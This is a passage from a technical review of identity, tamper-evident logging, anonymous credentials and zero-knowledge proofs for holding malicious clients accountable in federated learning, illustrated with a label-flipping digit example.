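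Creating a false identity can take very little computing time or money. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) includes a comparison system that requires five seconds of processor time for each new identity, so one processor could enrol a thousand in under an hour and a half. *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a 'thriving underground market', study finds* (Min, 2025) reports that fake social media accounts can pass verification for as little as 8 cents, which is a rough guide to how much protection weak identity checks give. The University of Cambridge index behind that figure shows high prices in Japan and Australia because of SIM card costs and photo ID rules. The ID rules raise prices by reintroducing someone who checks documents.

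An entry requirement, such as a computational puzzle, limits how many identities an attacker can hold. *SybilControl* presents its puzzles as a way to limit an adversary's influence, not to keep the adversary out. Meeting the requirement is no evidence of a client's intent. In the digit example, the record would contain twelve identical entries, with nothing to distinguish the honest holder of the 1s from the two clients mislabelling them.

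An entry fee can keep out honest clients without deterring malicious ones. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which rich players feel the loss of money a hundredth as much as poor ones. Cheating gains 1 unit, so a fee must exceed 100 units to deter the rich. Poor players have no reason to pay that much, since they can expect to gain only about 10 units over their lifetime in the game. Similarly, a fee that hardly affects a well-funded saboteur might keep out a small clinic with unusual patients.

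### An identity gate for health records

Hospitals already have identities that are hard to duplicate, because public authorities license them. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) presents TBFL, a system that relies on these identities. A trusted issuer, such as a licensing board or health ministry, checks a hospital's documents and signs a credential for the hospital's key, with an expiry date. A program on a shared ledger keeps the list of authorised keys. In each round, every hospital records a digest of its update (a short fingerprint that would change if the update did) on the ledger and sends the update itself to the server. The server combines only updates that match a digest from an authorised key.

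The test was to predict deaths in hospital, using 546,028 admissions divided among ten simulated hospitals. From round 10, between 2 and 15 Sybils joined, making up 17% to 60% of the participants. The score was the probability that the model ranks a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, so random guessing scores 0.5.

In the test closest to the digit example, the Sybils trained on real records with the labels reversed. With plain averaging, ten Sybils cut the score to 0.250. Taking the median of each parameter, a standard robust method, worked well against five Sybils (0.883), but the score fell to 0.186 against ten, when honest hospitals were no longer a majority. With the gate and plain averaging, the score was 0.873, about the same as without an attack. Across all the training runs, the ledger rejected all 15,785 of the Sybils' attempts to record an update.

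Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge that the gate keeps Sybils out by construction, provided the issuer is honest and the server follows the protocol. The experiments show that the software enforces the rule and how much damage the rule prevents. They cannot measure how hard it would be to fool a real licensing board, which is what an attacker would have to do to get a false identity in TBFL.

In the more revealing test, the attackers had genuine credentials. When the largest hospital reversed its own labels, the gate with plain averaging scored an average of 0.746 over three runs, with one run as low as 0.480. When the two largest hospitals attacked, the average was 0.411. Adding the median after the gate raised that average to 0.893, so Tertulino and colleagues recommend using both. That probably wouldn't work in the digit example, where the attackers outnumber the one honest holder of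 1s.

Tertulino and colleagues say the same issuer could exclude Sybils just as well without the ledger, at negligible cost, by signing ordinary certificates for the server to check. Their ledger added about 1% to training time on a local machine. They estimate its fees at $28 a round for ten hospitals on the main Ethereum network, or 14 cents on a cheaper network built on top of it. The ledger lets members check for themselves whom the issuer admitted and which updates were accepted. A corrupt issuer could still invent hospitals, but the ledger would hold a public record of their admission.

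### Open enrolment and known institutions

Some projects admit anyone. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter language model without controlling who registered, and paid contributors in tokens. *Covenant-72B* (2026) used the same incentive system to train a 72-billion-parameter model, with participants joining and leaving during the run. Both judge contributions as they arrive, which makes sense when a name reveals so little about who is behind it. An excluded contributor loses future payments under that name, and perhaps some standing, but can register again under another.

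*Agora* (2026) calls a system "permissionless" even though a central Authorizer controls admission, issuing credentials and assigning each participant its part of the model. Participants then check one another's credentials without contacting the Authorizer, so training has no leader.

In a consortium of hospitals, by contrast, a member cannot take on a new identity without giving up its licence, its contracts and probably its patients. The members can sign an agreement setting out their duties, and a court can award damages against any member that breaches it. The penalty can therefore be far larger than any deposit, and the hospital will still exist to pay it.

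That also makes mistakes more serious. A key shows which hospital's credential somebody used, and an intruder who steals the key can poison the model in the hospital's name. TBFL lets the issuer revoke a credential, but this blocks only updates recorded after the revocation. For earlier updates, the hospital would have to persuade the other participants that someone else had used its key.

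## Tamper-evident logs: what a replay can prove

Once a client has a key that it cannot easily replace, its signed messages can serve as evidence against it. But somebody could still delete, reorder or invent messages before anyone investigates. PeerReview guards against this without a trusted record keeper. Each node keeps its own log in a form that reveals tampering, and a few other nodes, called its witnesses, rerun its program on the logged inputs to check whether it sent the messages it should have.

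In federated learning, replaying a log works well for checking the server, because anyone with the clients' updates can repeat its averaging, but badly for checking clients, because nobody else has their training data.

### The hash chain

PeerReview relies on a hash function $H$, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint. Entry $k$ in a node's log has a sequence number $s_k$, a type $t_k$ (such as "sent" or "received") and some content $c_k$, and the node computes

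$$h_k = H(h_{k-1} \,\|\, s_k \,\|\, t_k \,\|\, H(c_k))$$

where $\|$ means writing one item after another. The chain starts from a value that everyone knows. Each hash depends on the one before it, so $h_k$ depends on every entry up to $k$. If the node alters entry 3, the hash of entry 3 changes, and so does every later hash. The formula uses $H(c_k)$ in place of the content, so a checker can verify the chain without seeing every message in full.

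The chain alone would not stop a node from rewriting an entry and recomputing all the hashes after it. The node therefore signs the pair $(s_k, h_k)$ and gives it to another node. Haeberlen and colleagues call this signed pair an authenticator. It takes only 156 bytes in their implementation, but it commits the node to its whole log up to that point. If the node later produces a different history, the hashes will not match the authenticator, and anyone holding it can prove the tampering.

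### From a message to a verdict

When a client sends an update to the server, it logs the message and attaches an authenticator for the new entry. The server checks the authenticator, logs the message as received, and returns an acknowledgement with its own authenticator. The server can then prove that the client sent the update, and the client can prove that the server received it. Neither can log a message that the other never sent, because the entry would lack the other's signature.

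A dishonest node might keep two logs, each with a valid chain, and show them to different nodes. In the storage example, it would record the loan of 8 units in one log and the loan of 5 in the other. To catch this, nodes forward the authenticators they receive to the sender's witnesses. A witness takes the earliest and latest authenticators, asks the node for every entry in between, and checks that all the others fit on that chain. Any that come from a second log won't fit. The witness also looks in the log for authenticators from third parties and forwards them to those parties' witnesses, so a node cannot protect an accomplice by failing to forward the accomplice's authenticators.

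The witness then replays the log. It starts a reference copy of the node's program from a recent snapshot, feeds in the recorded inputs, and compares the outputs with those in the log. Any difference proves a fault. Other nodes don't have to trust the witness, because they can run the same test on the same log segment.

If a node does not hand over its log, the witnesses issue a challenge that any correct node could answer. One kind contains two authenticators, which show that the log entries between them must exist. Another contains a message that the node has not acknowledged. Until the node answers, correct nodes suspect it and can refuse to deal with it.

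Haeberlen and colleagues tested this on a system in which 100 clients passed a video stream to one another. A freeloader that refused to forward anything lost its own stream. One that forwarded only when challenged still received most of the video but had to send more traffic than if it had cooperated.

### How many witnesses a node needs

Completeness, the guarantee that detectable faults are discovered, requires every node to be correct or have at least one correct witness. In the digit example, two witnesses per client are enough if the server is honest, because each attacker has only one possible accomplice. If the server might collude with both attackers, each node needs three witnesses.

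A large system can save work by accepting a small risk. If a fraction $\varphi$ of the nodes is faulty and each node has $\psi$ randomly chosen witnesses, the chance that all of one node's witnesses are faulty is about $\varphi^\psi$. The chance that this happens to none of $N$ nodes is about $(1-\varphi^\psi)^N$. To keep the risk of even one all-faulty set down to $P_f$, each node needs

$$\psi = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\left(1-(1-P_f)^{1/N}\right)}{\ln \varphi} \right\rceil$$

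witnesses, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 nodes, 30% of them faulty, and a 0.1% risk, the top line is about −13.8 and the bottom line about −1.2. The ratio is 11.5, so each node needs 12 witnesses. Removing the risk entirely would take 300.

Witnesses add a lot of overhead because each one repeats the node's work. When Haeberlen and colleagues gave each of four file servers two witnesses, throughput fell to about a third. In an email system, five witnesses per node raised average traffic from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second. They estimated that the email system could guarantee detection for about 130 nodes on home broadband of the time, if 10% of nodes were faulty. It could grow beyond 10,000 nodes if its users accepted a one-in-a-million risk that all the witnesses in a set were faulty and the same risk of missing any given fault.

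Having too few witnesses lets some faulty nodes escape but never causes a correct node to be exposed, which seems the right way for an accountability system to fail.

### Determinism, identity and private data

Replay proves something only if the program is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Otherwise, an honest node could fail the test by chance. Replay can still work for programs that use random numbers or the time of day if they log the random seed (the number from which a program generates its random choices) and the time of each event.

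A replay can confirm which random choices followed from a logged seed, but not that the node chose the seed fairly. Suppose the server picks five of the twelve clients each round. It could try seeds until one selected both attackers, then log that seed. A replay would not detect this. Preventing it requires a seed that the server does not control.

Strong identities matter because the formula counts faulty nodes, and an attacker who can register extra names raises $\varphi$. Nodes also must not be able to choose their own witnesses. In peer-to-peer systems, PeerReview assigns each node the witnesses whose identifiers are closest to its own, so a node that could pick its identifier could get its accomplices as witnesses.

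The checked part of a program also has to be open to inspection, so Haeberlen and colleagues advise not checking any part that handles private information. In their email system, witnesses checked how nodes stored and delivered encrypted messages, but not the encryption itself. A federated learning system that followed this advice would not check local training, where data poisoning happens.

### Replaying the server

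PeerReview (2007) predates the term "federated learning", but it suits the server's job well. If clients sign their updates and the example counts used to weight them, anyone who holds these messages can repeat the averaging and compare the result with the model that the server signed.

The server then can't invent an update for a client, because it can't forge the client's signature. It also can't double the weight of a client it favours or leave out an update it has acknowledged. It can still refuse to acknowledge an update and claim that it arrived too late, and the others can then suspect the server but not expose it. A replay shows that the server used the number of examples a client claimed, but not whether the client has that many.

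Computers round after each addition, so the order of the terms can change the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. This difference is too small to matter to the model, but the two results have different hashes. The protocol therefore has to fix the order and precision of the sum, or use whole numbers, as secure aggregation does.

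The server might also equivocate by sending different models to different clients, which could frame an honest client. If the server sends the honest holder of the 1s an altered model and later claims to have sent everyone the same one, the client's honest update, computed from the altered model, might look like sabotage when compared with the other eleven. The client can defend itself if the server signed the model it sent. Two different models signed by the server for the same round would prove the server's fault, provided the protocol requires one model for everyone.

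Clients can find such discrepancies early by comparing the hash of the model they received with a shared checkpoint, which is a hash everyone can see. Each client should also sign the hash of its starting model together with its update, so that investigators can later judge the update against that model.

Witnesses who repeat the averaging normally see every client's update, and those updates may reveal private data. With secure aggregation, they could repeat the sum on the masked values without learning any client's update. The log could still help detect a server that reports the wrong sum, but an investigator looking for a malicious client would have only the masked values to examine.

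### Replaying a client

A witness can't repeat a client's training without the client's training examples, so it has to accept the update as an outside input, without checking how it was computed.

Training is hard to repeat exactly, even with access to the data. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a method in which a trusted auditor retrains a model and compares its saved versions with the trainer's. Each side stores hashes of its versions in a Merkle tree, where each hash summarises the ones below it. If the top hashes differ, the two sides can trace the differences down the tree to find where the runs diverged, without exchanging every saved model. But uncontrolled rounding differences accumulate during training, so even two honest runs diverge and the comparison always fails. The auditor must control those differences before a mismatch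 can count as evidence of cheating.

### The log of the digit example

Suppose the twelve clients and the server had kept PeerReview logs for all 3,000 rounds. The logs would contain 36,000 signed updates, each with a round number, a claimed example count and the hash of the starting model. They would also contain the server's acknowledgements and the models it sent out. If the classifier has ten weights for each of an image's 784 pixels, one per digit, plus ten offsets, each update contains 7,850 numbers. At four bytes a number, the updates would take up about 1.1 gigabytes.

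| Possible misconduct | What the logs would establish |
|---|---|
| The server invents an update from the holder of the 1s | Exposed: the client's signature is missing |
| The server acknowledges that client's update but leaves it out | Exposed: the average does not match |
| The server ignores that client's update | Suspected, until it acknowledges the update |
| The server sends clients different models | Exposed, once someone compares the signed models |
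| An attacker sends two different updates in one round | Exposed, if the protocol allows only one |
| An attacker denies having sent an update | Refuted by its signature |
| An attacker trains on 1s labelled as 7s | Nothing |

In the experiment, only the last of these happened. Label flipping breaks no rule that a replay can check, so the logs would show no fault.

The log would still prevent the attackers from claiming that the server had altered their updates or that the honest client had sent them. It would also preserve evidence that a more informative test might use later.

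Storage gets harder with larger models. A single full update to a model with 72 billion parameters would take 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The designers might log only hashes instead, but a hash does not reveal what the update contained, so somebody must still keep the original, and a guilty client has a reason to delete its copy. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend keeping PeerReview's log entries for months in case evidence surfaces late, which seems sensible for backdoors that nobody notices until the model is in use.

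### When everyone has the same data

Replay can prove much more when the participants have no private data. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for volunteers who pool their computers to train a model on a public dataset. Every participant, or peer, has all the data. A public seed determines which examples each peer uses at each step, so each peer has only one correct gradient to report, and any other peer can recompute it.

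One step works as follows:

1. Each peer computes its gradient and broadcasts signed hashes of it, so it can't change its answer later.
2. The peers combine their gradients with a rule that limits how far outliers can move the result.
3. They jointly draw a random number. Each peer first commits to a secret number by publishing its hash, then reveals the number, and the result combines all of them. Nobody can choose a number after seeing the others'.
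4. The random number picks one or more validators and a peer for each to check. The validator recomputes that peer's gradient in place of doing its own work for the next step.
5. If the hashes differ, the validator accuses the peer. Everyone else then repeats the calculation and bans the peer if the accusation is right, or the accuser if it is wrong.

The order matters because malicious clients must commit to their gradients before they learn which clients will be checked. A malicious validator can go unpunished for clearing a colluding client, but it cannot arrange to be assigned to that client.

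Gorbunov and colleagues tested the system on an image classifier trained by 16 peers, seven of them malicious. The attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps, then attacked at every step until the others banned them. In one test they flipped labels, turning $l$ into $9-l$, the same kind of attack as in the digit example. Across the attacks tested, the honest peers usually banned all seven within 150 steps. With two validators per step, which used an eighth of the computing power, the model quickly recovered its earlier accuracy after every type of attack.

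A rough calculation suggests why so little checking is enough. With one validator drawn at random, the chance that an honest peer checks an attacker at the first step is 9/16 × 7/15, or about 26%. Finding the next attacker takes longer as others leave, but catching all seven should take about 37 steps on average. An attacker that cheats less often would last longer but do less damage.

The rule against label flipping can be enforced here because the correct labels are public. If everyone in the digit example had the same labelled images and used this system, a gradient computed from 1s labelled as 7s would fail the first check by an honest validator, and the validators would not have to judge the attacker's intent.

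The system needs an honest majority, and honest peers must get bit-for-bit identical results, because a small rounding difference would change the hash and could get one of them banned. Some faults are visible to only one peer, for instance when an attacker sends it the wrong data, so a peer can have another removed without proof if it leaves as well. An attacker can use the same rule to remove an honest peer. Gorbunov and colleagues point out that each use of the rule removes at least one attacker and at most one honest peer, so a malicious minority's share of the peers can only fall. With seven attackers among 16 peers, one use leaves six among 14, and their share falls from 43.8% to 42.9%.

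That trade is reasonable when peers are interchangeable, because losing an honest one only reduces the available computing power. It would be disastrous in the digit example, where one attacker could sacrifice itself to remove the only client with correctly labelled 1s. The remaining attacker would then be the only source of images of 1s, and the model would learn to classify them all as 7s.

Gorbunov and colleagues do not claim that their guarantees extend to private data. They cite a proof by He and colleagues that when participants' data differ and some participants are malicious, no method can guarantee an arbitrarily accurate model.

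### RollupFL

Some recent systems apply tamper-evident logs directly to federated learning. Chowdhury, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *RollupFL*, add a log to ordinary training without changing how the server combines updates. For each update, the log records the client, the round, the time, a hash of the update and some proof of origin. The system then links each round to the one before it:

$$H_t = H(H_{t-1} \,\|\, h(A_t) \,\|\, h(\theta_{t+1}))$$

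Here $A_t$ is the set of records for round $t$, and $\theta_{t+1}$ is the resulting model. This ties the record of what clients sent to the model the server produced. An auditor who has the updates can repeat the averaging and check the result against the hash.

In the simpler of two versions, the server keeps the log, so users have to trust the server not to rewrite it. In the other, clients sign their updates, and the server puts the hashes and signatures on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can secretly alter. Chowdhury and colleagues tested both on handwritten digits with 50 clients, 20 of whom took part in each of 20 rounds. The attackers either reversed the direction of their updates or sent enlarged ones meant to make the model misread the digit 0. Logging had no meaningful effect on the model's accuracy.

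| | No log | Server's log | Blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per round with plain averaging | 44 ms | 50 ms | 137 ms |
| Attackers identified, at 30% malicious | not reported | 65% | 95% |
| "Tamper detection", at 30% malicious | not reported | 58% | 92% |

The blockchain roughly tripled the time per round, mainly because writing to the ledger was slow. The extra tenth of a second would hardly matter in a round lasting several minutes. A ledger serving thousands of clients might be much slower, but the experiment did not test one.

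The identification results are harder to interpret. Chowdhury and colleagues credit the blockchain's higher score to its signatures and permanent records, but a signature shows who sent an update, not whether it was malicious. Both versions cover the same updates, so a test for reversed or unusually large ones should work about equally well on either. Chowdhury and colleagues describe attribution from the server's log as mostly heuristic, and they don't explain what rule raises the rate to 95% with the blockchain. They also don't report how often the system blamed honest clients. That rate is essential for judging accountability, because a system that accused every client would identify all the attackers.

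"Tamper detection" has a similar problem. Chowdhury and colleagues define it as the share of malicious updates detected during verification, which is different from detecting changes to the record. A signature check should fail every time someone alters a signed update, not 92% of the time, and it should pass when a client signs a poisoned update that nobody then alters.

The attacks were also easier to recognise than the one in the digit example. A reversed update points the wrong way and an enlarged one is unusually large, but a client that flips labels trains normally and sends an ordinary-looking update. Chowdhury and colleagues leave label flipping to future work, along with attackers who change their behaviour over time. They acknowledge that their system depends on stable identities and on clients keeping their keys safe, and that the audit happens only after training. RollupFL can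 help reconstruct who sent what, but its results don't show that auditors can reliably use a log to distinguish a malicious client from an unusual one.

### Recording how the model was made

A log can also cover decisions made before and after training. *Towards an Accountable and Reproducible Federated Learning* (Baracaldo, Anwar and colleagues, 2022) extends the FactSheet, a document that describes how an AI system was built and tested. Clients and the server sign statements about what they did and store them on a ledger shared by the project's members. A client records where its data came from, a hash of the data, how it prepared the data, and the settings and updates from each round. The server records the models it sent and the updates it used.

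The project's owner writes rules, and software checks these statements against them, for example to see whether everyone used the agreed settings or whether the server included all clients equally often. An auditor gets a summary with the results and supporting evidence. The prototype trained a model to sort suggestions that residents had sent to German cities. In one sample entry, a client states that it has 703 training examples and gives their hash.

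Many of these checks would catch ordinary mistakes, which may be more common than attacks. If one hospital lists age in the first column and another lists weight, the model will learn meaningless patterns, and the preparation records should show why. The checks also compare the model the server reports sending with the one the client reports receiving. A mismatch shows that something went wrong, but not which report is false. PeerReview can settle that dispute because each side holds the other's signature on the message.

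The most useful log entry for the digit example is the hash of the dataset, which each attacker would have to record before training. If an attacker recorded the hash of the mislabelled images, an auditor allowed to inspect them could confirm that they matched the hash and see that the 1s had the wrong labels. If it recorded the hash of a clean dataset but trained on another, the auditor could repeat the training on the clean data, with the same random choices and rounding, and find that the results did not match the attacker's updates.

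Either way, the auditor has to see the data. Baracaldo and colleagues leave ways to reproduce the process privately, including cryptographic ones, to future work. Without such a method, an attacker can refuse to share its dataset on the same privacy grounds as an honest hospital. An agreement could treat refusal as a breach, but then every honest member would also have to let an auditor examine its patients' records whenever someone accused it.

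## Checking private updates: proofs, anonymous credentials and attested hardware

An auditor can sometimes enforce a rule about private data without seeing the data. Two servers can jointly measure an update that neither can read, a client can prove that it followed a procedure, and a processor can certify which program handled the data. These methods differ in which rules they can enforce and whom an outsider must trust when told that a client failed the check.

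### Measuring an update that nobody sees

A cap on the size of each update stops a client from multiplying its update by a thousand, but under secure aggregation the server cannot measure any single update. *PINE* (Rothblum et al., 2023) enforces the cap with two servers. The client writes its update as a list of whole numbers $x$, picks a random list $x_0$, and sends $x_0$ to one server and $x_1 = x - x_0$ to the other. All arithmetic is modulo a large number $q$, so each share looks random on its own. If $q$ were 101, the client might split a 5 into 88 and 18, since their sum, 106, equals 5 modulo 101. Each server adds up its shares from all the clients, and adding the two totals gives the sum of the updates.

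The rule is that the squared length of the update must not exceed a bound $B$:

$$\sum_i x_i^2 \le B$$

The client attaches a short proof that lets the servers check the sum of the squared entries modulo $q$ without learning the entries themselves. But a cheating client can exploit the modulus. Suppose $q$ is 101 and the limit on the sum, $B$, is 25. The squares of the list (10, 1) sum to 101, over four times the limit, but 101 is 0 modulo 101, so the list would pass as if it had length zero.

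Earlier systems prevented this by making the client share every bit of every number separately, which increases communication at least 16-fold. PINE tests for the wraparound instead. It multiplies $x$ entry by entry by a random list of −1s, 0s and 1s, then adds up the results. With two entries and a limit of 25, an honest client's total can never exceed 7 in absolute value. For (10, 1), the absolute value is 9, 10 or 11 whenever the first random entry isn't zero, so repeating the test a few times will catch it. For longer lists, an honest client's total is very likely, but not certain, to be small, and most of the paper's mathematics shows that lists that wrap around usually give large totals.

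With 64-bit numbers and an error rate of about one in a quadrillion, the check adds 22% to the communication for an update of 10,000 numbers and 0.13% for one of ten million. The digit classifier has 7,850 parameters, so its overhead would be somewhat above 22%. The update stays private only if the two servers don't pool their shares, since anyone with both can add them and read the update.

Rothblum and colleagues say that a cap limits the damage from poisoning but can't prevent it. In the digit example, both attackers compute their updates by ordinary training, so they would pass. The cap must also allow the largest honest update. An attacker whose natural update is half that size can double it and still pass, and by the earlier rough calculation, that attacker can then do as much harm as two.

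### A credential for an anonymous client

PINE's servers drop an update that fails verification. If the clients are anonymous, ten failures might come from ten members who each made one mistake, or from one member who keeps submitting bad updates. *VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) adds a way to tell these cases apart without naming anyone too early. It is designed for a consortium whose members don't want to reveal which rounds they joined.

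To enrol, a client picks a secret number $u$. The issuer checks who the client is and signs a credential for $u$ without seeing it. It also stores $J = K^u$, where $K$ is public, next to the client's name in a private directory. The arithmetic is chosen so that nobody can feasibly work out $u$ from $J$. The client can then show that it has a valid credential, randomising what it presents each time so that nobody can match two showings.

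In each round, the client does the following:

1. It splits its update and prepares one PINE message for each of the two servers, which VeilFL calls aggregators.
2. It computes a round pseudonym $N = \hat g^u$, where $\hat g$ comes from the public record of that round.
3. It encrypts a tracing handle $U = g^u$, where $g$ is fixed, so that only a committee can decrypt it.
4. It proves that the credential, the pseudonym and the encrypted handle all contain the same $u$. The proof also covers the hashes of both PINE messages.

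One proof includes both hashes because each aggregator sees only half the update. Two separate credential proofs would show that each half came from some member, but not that the halves belong to the same update.

A client that submits twice in a round produces the same pseudonym twice, because $\hat g$ hasn't changed. In the next round $\hat g$ is different, and nobody can connect the new pseudonym to the old one. Before running PINE, the aggregators group the submissions by pseudonym and discard any group with more than one submission. Resending an identical message after a network failure doesn't count as a second submission.

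### From a fault to a name

VeilFL recognises two kinds of fault: a duplicate submission and a PINE rejection. In both cases, the aggregators sign a record, and a public log checks the signatures and the client's proof before confirming the record.

A tracing committee then decrypts the handle $U$, which it can do only if a threshold number of its members take part. The issuer's directory doesn't contain $U$, so $U$ doesn't identify anyone. But the handle is the same in every round, so the faults linked to it can be counted in the log.

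Once the log holds $q$ distinct faults under one handle, a separate identification committee can find the name. It holds a secret key $\kappa$, shared among its members, which satisfies $K = g^\kappa$. It computes

$$U^\kappa = g^{u\kappa} = K^u = J$$

and the issuer looks up $J$ in the directory. With toy numbers modulo 23, take $g = 2$, $u = 3$ and $\kappa = 4$, so that $K$ is 16 and $U$ is 8. The directory contains $16^3$, which is 2 modulo 23, and the committee gets the same entry from $8^4$.

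Mishra and colleagues require several faults because a client may exceed the bound by accident. They contrast their approach with systems such as WhiteCloak, which block a misbehaving anonymous client but never identify it. Renewing a credential doesn't clear a client's record, because the new credential contains the same $u$.

On a laptop processor, creating a submission took a median of 2.11 milliseconds and verifying one took 3.01, or 1.86 per submission when verified in batches of 1,000. The public part of a submission is 608 bytes. When five of nine committee members had to act, each kind of opening took less than 4.3 milliseconds. These times exclude PINE's own computation, network communication and training, so a complete system would be slower.

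### What each fault proves

The two kinds of fault leave very different evidence. Anyone can check that two submissions have valid proofs, come from the same round and share a pseudonym. Only someone who knows $u$ could have made both, so an outsider can tell that they came from one credential without trusting the aggregators. The aggregators' signatures also show that both submissions arrived complete.

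A PINE rejection depends on private messages that are never sent to the log. The log can show that both aggregators reported a failure, but it can't be used to repeat the test. A duplicate exposes the holder of the credential, whereas the only public evidence for a rejection is the two aggregators' reports. Both count equally towards $q$, so VeilFL could name a client based entirely on rejections that no outsider can check.

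Mishra and colleagues prove that their system is non-frameable, meaning that an honest client that submits at most once per round has only a negligible chance of acquiring a confirmed fault. Their proof covers three ways to frame someone:

- **Forging a submission in the victim's name.** The forger would have to know $u$. Anyone who could reliably produce such forgeries could also compute $u$ from $g^u$, which cryptographers believe to be infeasible.
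- **Inventing a duplicate.** The honest client made at most one of the two submissions, so at least one has to be a forgery of this kind.
- **Getting a genuine submission rejected.** Aggregators that follow the protocol accept any correct proof, and a message altered on the way no longer matches its hash. PINE's software occasionally fails to produce a proof for an honest update, but the client then sends nothing and incurs no fault.

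The last argument fails if the aggregators lie. Together they could sign a false rejection of any submission. One dishonest aggregator could probably also cause a false rejection alone by sending the other a wrong value during their joint check. The honest one would then sign the rejection without knowing it was false.

VeilFL has no appeal procedure, but its hashes might support one. An accused client that kept its two PINE messages could publish them. Anyone could then check them against the hashes, add the shares to recover the update, and measure it. This would make the update public, which a client such as a hospital might reasonably refuse to do.

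### Whom VeilFL trusts

VeilFL divides the jobs of a trust authority among several parties, but it still relies on all of them.

| Party | What it must do | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Both aggregators | Follow the protocol and not collude | They read private updates or report false rejections |
| Issuer | Allow one active credential per account and keep the directory accurate | It gives one member several credentials or names the wrong member |
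| Tracing committee | Keep the number of corrupt members below its threshold | Members link a client's ordinary submissions across rounds |
| Identification committee | Keep the number of corrupt members below its threshold | Members name a client that has fewer than $q$ faults |
| Public log | Keep every entry and show everyone the same version | It hides faults or shows people different counts |

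No one may sit on both committees. The security proofs assume that the aggregators and the issuer follow the protocol but may try to learn from what they see. Mishra and colleagues also exclude Sybil registration, members who lend out their credentials, and harmful updates that stay within the bound. Network addresses can still identify a client unless it connects through an anonymising network.

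The two attackers in the digit example would fall under these exclusions. Each submits one update of ordinary size per round, so the log would contain no faults after 3,000 rounds. One adversary controls both, but they have separate credentials and therefore separate pseudonyms. If the adversary had only one credential and submitted twice per round to double its influence, the aggregators would discard both submissions each round. With $q = 3$, the committees could name the adversary after three rounds.

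Anonymity would also make a later investigation harder. The public log doesn't record ordinary submissions. Even if the aggregators kept the public parts of all 36,000 (only about 22 megabytes), an investigator couldn't tell which came from the same client. PeerReview's signed logs would at least preserve that link.

### Proofs about how an update was made

A server can use zero-knowledge proofs to show clients that it handled their updates correctly. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026), each client publishes a commitment to its update. The server then proves that it measured how similar the updates were, excluded those below a threshold, and combined the rest as the rules require. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the calculation on the updates, which a PeerReview witness would have to do. Generating and checking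 the proofs took minutes at the scale tested.

The server still sees every update. The public proof also hides which clients the server excluded, and how many, so that attackers cannot learn how to stay just inside the threshold. An honest hospital with unusual patients could therefore be excluded in every round without finding out.

A client can prove something about its own work. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, it commits to a dataset $D$ and a model $M$ and proves that

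$$M = \mathrm{Train}(D)$$

without revealing either. *ZKBoost* (2026), which does this for models built from decision trees, requires that anyone who produces a valid proof must actually know a dataset and a model that fit the equation. A federated client would commit to its data before training, then prove in each round that its update came from running the prescribed steps on that data, starting from the shared model. A client that wrote its update by hand would normally have no such proof, and neither would a free-rider that returned the model unchanged.

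To build the proof, the client breaks a training step into small equations and commits to every intermediate value. The verifier can check these with much less work than the training took. For example, to check that $C = AB$ for matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, a verifier can pick a random vector $r$ and compare $Cr$ with $A(Br)$. That takes three million multiplications instead of a billion, and a wrong $C$ will almost certainly fail. Many proof systems use a method called sumcheck, which applies similar random tests to values that the verifier never sees. For functions that don't reduce to adding and multiplying, the client proves that each input and output appear together in a public table.

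### What the proofs cost

Proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) took 15 minutes to prove one training step on 16 examples for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. In *SUMMER*, Li and Fan (2025) took 70.1 seconds to prove a step for a text model with 12 million parameters, though the models are too different for a direct comparison. Both methods combine the proofs of successive steps, so the final proof doesn't grow with the length of training.

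Some newer work covers much larger models by proving less. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers LoRA fine-tuning, which adjusts a language model by training a small set of extra parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports results for models with up to 13 billion parameters. In this scheme, the trainer proves how well a finished model scores on test texts, but doesn't prove that any training took place, despite the paper's title. The trainer must commit to the model before an auditor chooses the texts, so the trainer can't tailor the model to the test.

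| Source | Model | What the proof covers | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | 10 million parameters | One training step | 15 min | 0.13 s |
| Li and Fan | 12 million | One training step | 70.1 s | 0.02 s |
| Liang and colleagues | 1.1–1.5 billion | Scoring a finished model | 41–59 s | under 0.5 s |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | Scoring a finished model | 131 s | under 0.5 s |

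The times in the last two rows come from benchmarks of the main operations. Liang and colleagues left out training because every step adds a forward pass, a backward pass and a parameter update to what the trainer must prove, so longer runs take more work to prove.

A hospital that trains for 100 steps per round would need 25 hours for proofs at 15 minutes a step, or about two hours at 70.1 seconds. Two hours might be acceptable for a consortium that runs one round a week, but it is much too slow for phones. The digit classifier is over a thousand times smaller than either of these models, so its proofs should take much less time.

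Proving a model's accuracy takes less computation than proving its training, but doesn't suit clients with different data. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (2025), each client commits to its local model, receives a public test set and proves the model's accuracy on that set. Suppose the clients in the digit example trained for so long between rounds that each local model learned to give only one answer. The model from the honest client that holds the 3s would answer "3" to everything and score about 10% on an even mix of digits, about the same as an attacker's model that answers "7" to everything.

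### A valid proof over false labels

A proof of training can't detect the digit attackers because the labels are part of $D$. If an attacker commits to images of 1s labelled as 7s and trains on them as instructed, then $M = \mathrm{Train}(D)$ is true, and the proof should be valid.

The proof does limit the attacker to updates it can obtain by training on some dataset. Like a logged hash of the dataset, the proof also prevents the attacker from showing an auditor a clean copy later.

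The consortium could require a trusted laboratory to sign every label, and each client could prove in zero knowledge that its labels carry valid signatures. That would stop the attackers unless they could deceive the laboratory, but it would also make the laboratory a trust authority.

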